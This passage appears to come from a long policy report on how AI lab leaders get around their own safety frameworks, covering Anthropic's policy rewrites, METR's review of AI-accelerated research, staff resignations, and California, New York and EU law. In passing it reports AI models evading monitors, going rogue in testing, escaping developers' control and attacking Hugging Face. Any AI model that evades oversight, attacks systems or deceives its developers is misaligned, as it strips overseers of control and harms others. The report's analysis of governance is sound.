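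If a researcher with that access had copied and sold the weights under the earlier text, critics could have argued that Anthropic had failed to meet its own standard. The same theft would be just as harmful under the new text, but it would fall outside what the company had promised to prevent. The exclusion could cover many people at a lab where researchers routinely work with models.

Anthropic disclosed the change in its list of policy versions. It also said it was applying the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, having not established that the model was dangerous enough to require it. This partly defends the change, but the weaker text also applied to later, more capable models. Given the timing, Anthropic may have been unable to meet the old wording by the release date. A company checking its compliance before a launch is also likely to notice an unclear sentence and fix it, and outsiders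 can't tell which happened.

A much bigger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic defended the change by arguing that it should not pause alone.

This rewrite meets three of the four conditions for a legitimate override fairly well. The board had the authority to approve it, the company had thought about the danger for years, and it published the new text and its reasons. Answerability is weaker, because nobody outside the company could reverse the decision, and the public, who lost protection, had no say in it.

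Anthropic removed the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. A lab that breaks such a promise commits a violation that any newspaper can report, whereas withdrawing it a year earlier only changes a document. The public gets about the same protection either way, although a lab that withdraws its promise has at least been honest about what it will do.

### Elon Musk and Grok's image generator

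Around the start of 2026, users of X found they could get Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases of children, so that they appeared nearly naked. In January, a source with knowledge of the situation at xAI told CNN that Elon Musk had long been unhappy about limits on Grok. CNN also reported that he had complained at a staff meeting shortly before the scandal about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Several of xAI's safety staff left the company around the same time.

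Musk replied on X that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that people who used it to create illegal material would face the consequences. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

If CNN's source is right, Musk probably put pressure on his staff. An engineer who hears the owner complain about a filter can tell what he wants done without an order. But the complaint doesn't prove that anyone removed a safeguard because of it. It's also unclear which rule Musk would have been overriding. A chief executive who openly decides that an image generator should have fewer limits is setting company policy, which is part of his job, even if the policy is terrible.

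### How fast was Anthropic speeding up?

The threshold disputed in autumn 2026 concerns automated research. Anthropic crosses it if it observes, or expects, AI doubling the speed of progress. The threshold is meant to give early warning of a loop in which each model helps build a better successor faster than people can check the results.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and lists a new threshold for automated research among the policy changes since February, so the company had changed the threshold before measuring itself against it. The change isn't suspicious in itself, because a vague threshold is hard to apply and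 needs to be made more precise.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

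Anthropic's policy defines a doubling as two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. At 1.97 times the old pace, a year brings about 23.6 months of progress. That is about eleven days short of a doubling, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true of the central estimate, but it left out that this estimate was very close to 2 and that Anthropic itself had doubts. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

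METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking the models had not crossed it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how candidly Anthropic described a close call.

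On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though rates of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is broader than METR's finding, which covers only tasks with a clear right answer, where AI improves most visibly.

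METR's evidence included a composite of many benchmark scores, which since October 2025 had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Brinsa reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR also saw internal evidence that it found more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

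Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted material, compared METR's published findings with Anthropic's policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The weak point in this reading is that the two baselines differ. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared it with an average over 19 months. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. A doubling by METR's measure could therefore fall short of a doubling by the policy's.

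Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of its co-founders, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the exact speedup was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to warn investors about its risks. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing:

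| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| August | AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two |
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
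| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's research as a whole. The policy also lets Anthropic cross the threshold by either expecting or observing a doubling. Including expected doublings makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a lab built the model, so a lab that waits for them will always find out late.

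Outsiders have no good way to check this determination. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions to METR's study also covered forecasts for future models. The statement that the company had met one of its most serious warning thresholds first appeared in a long financial document, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications and would publish more reports.

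An understated report would be evidence of an override if a leader had told the staff who wrote it to lower the estimate or remove the doubts, but nobody has shown that. Anthropic also had little to gain under its own rules by staying below the threshold. Crossing it triggers plans for more logging, security research and testing, which the company can largely schedule for itself, and no longer triggers a pause. The November announcement is closer to the opposite of an override, because Anthropic applied the threshold to itself based on a forecast.

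Still, the announcement has less serious consequences for Anthropic than it would have had before the company dropped its promise to pause. If such a promise had still covered this threshold, Anthropic would have had to show in November that its safeguards were adequate or stop. A chief executive facing that choice has a much stronger reason to want the estimate to come out at 1.97.

### Three people who resigned

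Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on keeping AI systems under human control, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to The Next Web, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, and dissolved the team after both men left. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. If the team never got its share, OpenAI broke its pledge, but the pledge was not a rule about which models it could release.

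Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. In his announcement on X, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares, so he gave up a good deal of money by leaving.

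The best-known reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. He agreed more than he disagreed, and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He was giving his personal view, not the company's answer.

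David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes the essay. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this method becomes more dangerous as the models improve. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also called OpenAI's culture "broken" in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

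An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra the same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision counts against the view that OpenAI's leaders always put the launch first. It doesn't refute Robinson, who criticized the general level of care and had left before the decision.

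A resignation doesn't prove an override either. In their best-known statements, none of the three named a required test that a leader skipped or a safeguard that a leader ordered staff to remove. They objected to their companies' priorities, and a lab can have reckless priorities while following every rule it has written, particularly if the rules let the chief executive accept whatever risk remains. Robinson's job makes him a good witness on how carefully OpenAI worked, but his complaint about its culture isn't evidence that anyone broke a rule.

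Some lab leaders seem to share the worries behind these exits. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Some of the people with the most power over the rules evidently think the rules aren't enough. They may also find it easier to ask a government to slow everyone down than to slow down first.

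Resignations matter mostly for how they affect later enforcement. When a senior safety researcher leaves, the remaining staff have one fewer ally if they want to object to a release. Reorganizations can have a similar effect. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has merged its safety work into its research division, and that Johannes Heidecke, whose job had included testing for dangerous capabilities, is leaving. Mark Chen, the head of research, said the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. It may well do so, but it also means that the people who test the models answer to an executive whose main job is to build them.

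### The count by route

Six cases involve a specific rule or restriction and a plausible claim that somebody with authority got past it.

| Route | Cases | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 1 (GPT-4 in India) | Microsoft confirmed it, but the decision-maker is unknown |
| Exception | 1 (GPT-4 Turbo) | Disputed, and nobody appears to have granted one |
| Risk acceptance | 0 | No public record of a lab leader overruling a written warning |
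| Pressure | 2 (GPT-4o, Grok's images) | Unnamed staff or sources |
| Rule change | 2 (Anthropic in 2025 and 2026) | The published texts |

The count for risk acceptance is zero, even though labs accept some risk whenever they release a powerful model. OpenAI did so when it released Astra in September 2026, knowing that the model could sometimes evade its monitors. But there is no sign that the Safety Advisory Group objected, and a leader who follows the group's advice hasn't overridden it. Leaders may also have rejected the group's advice without announcing it, since OpenAI's framework doesn't require them to.

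Critics also accuse OpenAI of departing from its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026, but OpenAI disputes this. If the critics are right, there have been two violations.

Taken at face value, the record suggests that labs used to break or dodge their rules and now mostly rewrite them. The only confirmed violation dates from 2022, and both rule changes came in 2025 or later. Such a shift is plausible because the joint board's approval in 2022 was a fairly simple requirement that a company could fail to meet, whereas today's frameworks give leaders so much discretion that they seldom need to break them.

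But six cases are very few, and they aren't a fair sample. A lab that changes a published framework publishes the change, whereas outsiders learn of a violation only if an employee or the company discloses it. If outsiders learned of every rule change but only one violation in five, the two known rule changes would be the true total, but about five violations would have occurred, not one. Violations would then outnumber rule changes, reversing the conclusion. Nobody knows what fraction of violations become public. The fraction is probably even lower for cases of pressure, because the person who gave in has a reason to keep quiet.

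The bias also distorts comparisons between labs, because a lab that published less would look cleaner in the table above, whatever its leaders had done. Both of the rule changes come from Anthropic, partly because it keeps a public list of what it changed. Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). There's no sign that anybody chose this, so it was a lapse rather than an override. Commenting on the same report, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad but wouldn't have expected the company to disclose them all, provided it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

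News coverage also favors overrides over compliance. Reporters have good reason to pursue a leak about Altman or Musk, and less reason to write about a chief executive who listened to the safety team and waited a month. The shelved Astra launch became news because OpenAI had a product to cancel. Outsiders are unlikely to hear about a leader who accepts a refusal before the company has announced anything. The record therefore misses some overrides and most of the times the rules worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often leaders comply.

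It's safer to call rule changes the labs' best-documented way around their safety rules than their most common one. The difference will matter more as frameworks grow looser, because a drop in known violations could mean that the labs have become more careful or that their rules forbid less.

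## What the law requires when a lab departs from its own rules

Until 2026, American labs generally faced no law specifically requiring them to keep the promises in their safety frameworks. That changed on January 1, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. It requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has stricter requirements of the same kind.

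*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out SB 53, explains why the law lets companies design their own precautions and lets the state check their claims. The companies have much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

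The law takes most of its content from the company's own rules, so it can hold leaders to those rules only if they can't easily rewrite or reinterpret them. Suppose a lab's framework forbids releasing a model until outsiders have tried to break its safeguards. If the chief executive skips that test, the lab has broken the law, but if the chief executive deletes the requirement first, there is no requirement left to enforce.

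### California

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these larger developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments, internal governance and the risks of using its models in-house. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

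By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

A company may change its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The deadline seems to run from the change itself, so leaders could delete a required test on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the change and justification on March 31. The attorney general might argue that the company was still bound by the old text, because that was the version the public could read, but the act doesn't settle this.

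SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its framework may escape a penalty for saying it complied, but it has still failed to comply.

The whistleblower rules come closest to dealing with overrides. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to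 share it with that person, so a safety tester could report the chief executive to the board without the chief executive automatically seeing the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a skipped test while working on something else probably isn't covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies, and a California Legislature analysis confirms that they removed contractors. The engineer still has some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law protects employees who report lawbreaking, which now includes a lab's violation of its own framework. It helps less if the engineer's complaint is that the chief executive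 has lawfully accepted too much risk.

The late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that must follow its framework, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The company pays, and the act sets no penalty for the executive who made the decision, whereas US financial law requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts.

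Suppose a lab would lose $50 million in sales by waiting a month for a missing safeguard. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, releasing the model immediately would be worth $49 million more than waiting. The attorney general would have to prove at least 50 violations to cancel that gain, and the act doesn't specify whether releasing a model without a required safeguard counts as one violation or as a new one each day.

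The chance of detection is also uncertain. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the act would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own rules. The final act doesn't require these audits, and the state instead relies on what companies publish, confidential summaries they send to its Office of Emergency Services, and employees who come forward.

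### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes, which she signed in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

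The original bill would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company's own framework allowed the release. The final version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), drops that ban and copies most of SB 53's duties nearly word for word. A large developer must follow its published framework, publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, and avoid misleading statements, with the same good-faith exception.

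California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York could therefore reject a framework that California would have to accept.

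New York also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. The act has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees would have to rely on the state's general labor law.

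### The federal attempt to displace state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Hochul signed both versions of the RAISE Act after the order, and in November 2026 the Carnegie report still included advice for California on how to implement SB 53.

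SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The second exception could matter to a lab that sells models to the Pentagon. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by October 2026, companies had begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. If self-regulation replaced the state laws, a lab's framework would again be mostly a promise. Regulators could still pursue a lab that deceived its customers, but they could no longer bring the simpler claim that it didn't follow its own rules.

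### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty whose terms a company can't set for itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public safety. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that breaks the code hasn't automatically broken the act, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complies.

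The safety chapter goes much further than the American laws in dividing responsibility within a company. A signatory can satisfy it by having one part of the board oversee risk and making particular managers responsible for the risks their own work creates. An executive who doesn't also run research or product development monitors how well those managers handle the risks, and internal auditors or outsiders check the whole process. OpenAI recently merged its safety work into its research division, which would be hard to reconcile with this arrangement unless an executive outside research monitors the risk. Even then, that executive would normally report to the chief executive.

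The chapter also requires signatories to report several kinds of override outside the company. When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, it must review whether it has followed the framework and list any departures, with the reasons. Before releasing a model in the EU, it must send the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk and describes how the company decided to proceed.

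The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be €300 million. A one-in-five chance of that fine would be an expected loss of €60 million, which is more than the $50 million that the lab in the earlier example gains by not waiting.

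### Which overrides are legal?

The table applies each law to the five routes. "The framework allows it" means that the company's own text gives the leader that power.

| Route | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Large fines if the company also fails its duties under the AI Act |
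| Exception | Legal if the framework allows it | Same as California | Legal only if the company still does enough to reduce the risk |
| Risk acceptance | Legal if the framework allows it, with a public summary of the risk assessment | Same as California | The company must justify it to the AI Office, and the Commission can disagree |
| Pressure | No direct ban, but the company may not retaliate against covered employees who report certain dangers or violations | No direct ban, and no special protection for employees | The code calls for independent monitoring and forbids retaliation |
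| Rule change | Legal, with published reasons within 30 days | Same as California | The AI Office receives the new text and the reasons, and the duty to reduce risk remains |

In the two American states, a leader can legally release a risky model if the company's framework leaves the decision to leadership, as OpenAI's does. The EU can object to the release itself, but it would have to show that the company did too little about the risk, which is harder than proving that it skipped a test.

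Pressure on staff is the hardest kind of override for any of these laws to address. If a chief executive pressures a tester into approving a model, the company can publish a favorable assessment and appear to comply. A published summary that hid her doubts might count as misleading, but the authorities would probably need her help to find out.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman announced that it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. But in its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was treating it as High anyway.

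OpenAI did put some safeguards in place. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's list, which includes safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. These mainly protect against people using the model to attack computers. The dispute was about a second set of safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

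The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required this second set for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

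The two sides disagreed on two questions. The first was what the framework meant. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and used the model's safety report to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

The second question was whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the top scores on benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

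OpenAI had no proof that the model had High cyber capability, but cautiously assumed that it did. It also had no definitive test of autonomy, yet it decided that the model fell short, which spared OpenAI from needing the disputed safeguards. An investigator should therefore examine the autonomy decision more closely. The difference in treatment doesn't show bad faith, since the indirect tests may have given a clear result.

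The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the unclear passage before the release and publish its reasons. OpenAI instead explained the passage in the model's safety report, which didn't settle whether it had interpreted the rule or changed it. A court would also have to decide how to read the framework's unclear passage. Courts often read ambiguous contracts against whoever wrote them, but a framework isn't a contract, and judges dislike penalizing anyone for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain.

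Even if OpenAI broke its framework, this may not have been an override. OpenAI says its safety group agreed with the decision, and no one has publicly alleged that Altman or anyone else overruled the group.

### What California has done since

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It has not publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. The office has turned its attention to a more serious event, in which OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

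Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved in that attack seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its whole framework, so the law can make the framework's rule about halting development at that level binding even if the company never releases the model.

But SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. An AI's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the catastrophic risk clearly increases. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

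In September the Midas Project made a second allegation under SB 53, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim might be easier to settle than the first, because anyone can check whether OpenAI has published the assessments.

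At the end of that month, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), added that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses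 the company of obstructing the investigation. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The complaint's title cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws have some advantages for the state. They don't require an incident to meet SB 53's definition, and they allow a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a fine. If the state wins, labs will learn that breaking internal safety rules can have legal consequences, mainly under these older laws.

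Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four other AI developers a few days earlier. Only the attorney general may collect penalties under SB 53, and the nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the unfair competition law.

### Does the law reward vague rules?

Suppose two labs build identical models that each refuse 94% of requests for help with hacking. The first lab's framework requires a refusal rate of 95%, while the second lab's requires safeguards that leadership considers sufficient. If both labs release their models, the first has broken California law and the second hasn't, although the models are equally dangerous to the public. The first lab's lawyers will probably advise it to adopt the second lab's vaguer wording.

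The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how unclear wording can help a company. If the framework had plainly required the second set of safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI could not have used its main defense.

It is harder to show that SB 53 has already made the labs' rules vaguer. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which fits the argument. But Anthropic's narrower security standard and the broad discretion in OpenAI's framework both predate the law's enactment, so the labs evidently had other reasons to limit their commitments.

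A lab that earns billions of dollars wouldn't rewrite its main safety document to avoid a $1 million fine under SB 53, though it might do so to avoid headlines or a larger lawsuit. Raising the maximum fine to $100 million would make labs more careful to follow their precise rules, but it would also give them a much stronger reason to avoid writing such rules.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, says the law requires only that you "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He was criticizing OpenAI, since such modest requirements make a violation more embarrassing. His description also fits a lab that starts with a vague plan, of which the law requires little.

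Defenders of this approach can reply that a company can't weaken a rule quietly, because it must publish the new text and its reasons. Journalists and rival labs can compare the versions, and legislators can cite the change when arguing for stricter law. Publishing the reasons also creates some legal risk. If a company wrote that it had changed a rule for clarity, when the real reason was that it couldn't meet the rule before a launch, the attorney general could argue that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state would need internal messages or a witness to prove this, but executives who know that such messages exist may hesitate to give a false reason.

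This reply is partly right. Anthropic's rewrite attracted plenty of attention, and outsiders could judge its argument because the company published it. But the attention didn't stop the change, and nobody can tell how many other changes a fear of publicity has prevented. This scrutiny also falls only on a company that had a precise rule to begin with, because a new lab that starts with a vague framework never has to explain why it is vague.

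Requiring more detail would address the incentive more directly. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. In the EU, vague wording helps a company less because the company must reduce systemic risks whatever its framework requires. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to define "in detail", for example by requiring each framework to name the tests a model must pass, the results that would block a release, and the person who can decide to go ahead anyway.

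## Checks built to bind the people in charge

Accountants have much longer experience than AI companies with leaders who bypass rules. Auditors call it management override when managers bypass controls that otherwise work. Suppose a company records a sale only when there is a signed contract. The control works all year until the last night of December, when the finance chief tells a clerk to enter a $2 million sale that never happened. The clerk knows this breaks the rule, but the finance chief can fire him if he refuses.

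### How auditors look for override

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, explains that managers can falsify accounts themselves or get employees to do it, in unpredictable ways, while the controls still appear to work. Auditors therefore have to test for management override in every audit, however good the company's controls look. *Addressing the risk of management override in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes the risk as present in every organization and says it is "virtually impossible" for controls to prevent it fully.

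Because the tests are compulsory, an auditor can ask a finance chief to justify an entry without suspecting or accusing her of anything. Under the American standard, auditors should not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. A junior security employee deciding whether to ask the finance chief about an alert can't say that the question is required.

Auditors start with journal entries, the lines that people add to a company's books. They pick out entries that are in rarely used accounts, made by people who don't normally make them, recorded at the end of the reporting period with little explanation, or for suspiciously round numbers. They also ask the staff who process entries whether they have noticed anything improper.

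Auditors next check estimates, such as the share of bills that customers won't pay, by comparing last year's estimates with what happened. If the finance chief predicted that 2% of bills would go unpaid and the true figure was 5%, she may have been unlucky. But if the low estimate also turned a loss into a reported profit, the auditor has reason to examine this year's estimates more closely.

Finally, auditors examine large transactions outside the company's normal business. They read the paperwork, check whether the right people approved the deal, and try to work out what it was for. A deal that is needlessly complex or that lets the company hit a financial target is a warning sign.

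Similar tests would work on an AI policy. An auditor could pull every exception approved within an hour or granted by an official who doesn't normally grant them. She could also compare last year's risk acceptances with the incidents that followed. Such tests would pick out records like the late acceptance in the Social Security case.

Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who finds evidence of a petty theft by a junior employee reports it to a suitable manager. The auditor must report fraud involving senior management directly to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, before issuing the audit report.

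A committee that hears only from the finance chief won't learn about her overrides unless she admits them, so it needs other sources too. *Management override of internal controls* (2005), a booklet from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), calls override "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention" in its subtitle. It advises audit committees to get information that doesn't pass through senior management, for example by talking to internal auditors and key employees and by running a strong whistleblower program.

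Even audits have a weak point because, as ICAEW notes, auditors in most cases report to the people who could commit the fraud. ICAEW suggests that auditors avoid telling these people too much about which tests they will run and when.

### What fraud investigators find

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

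| Rank of the main offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

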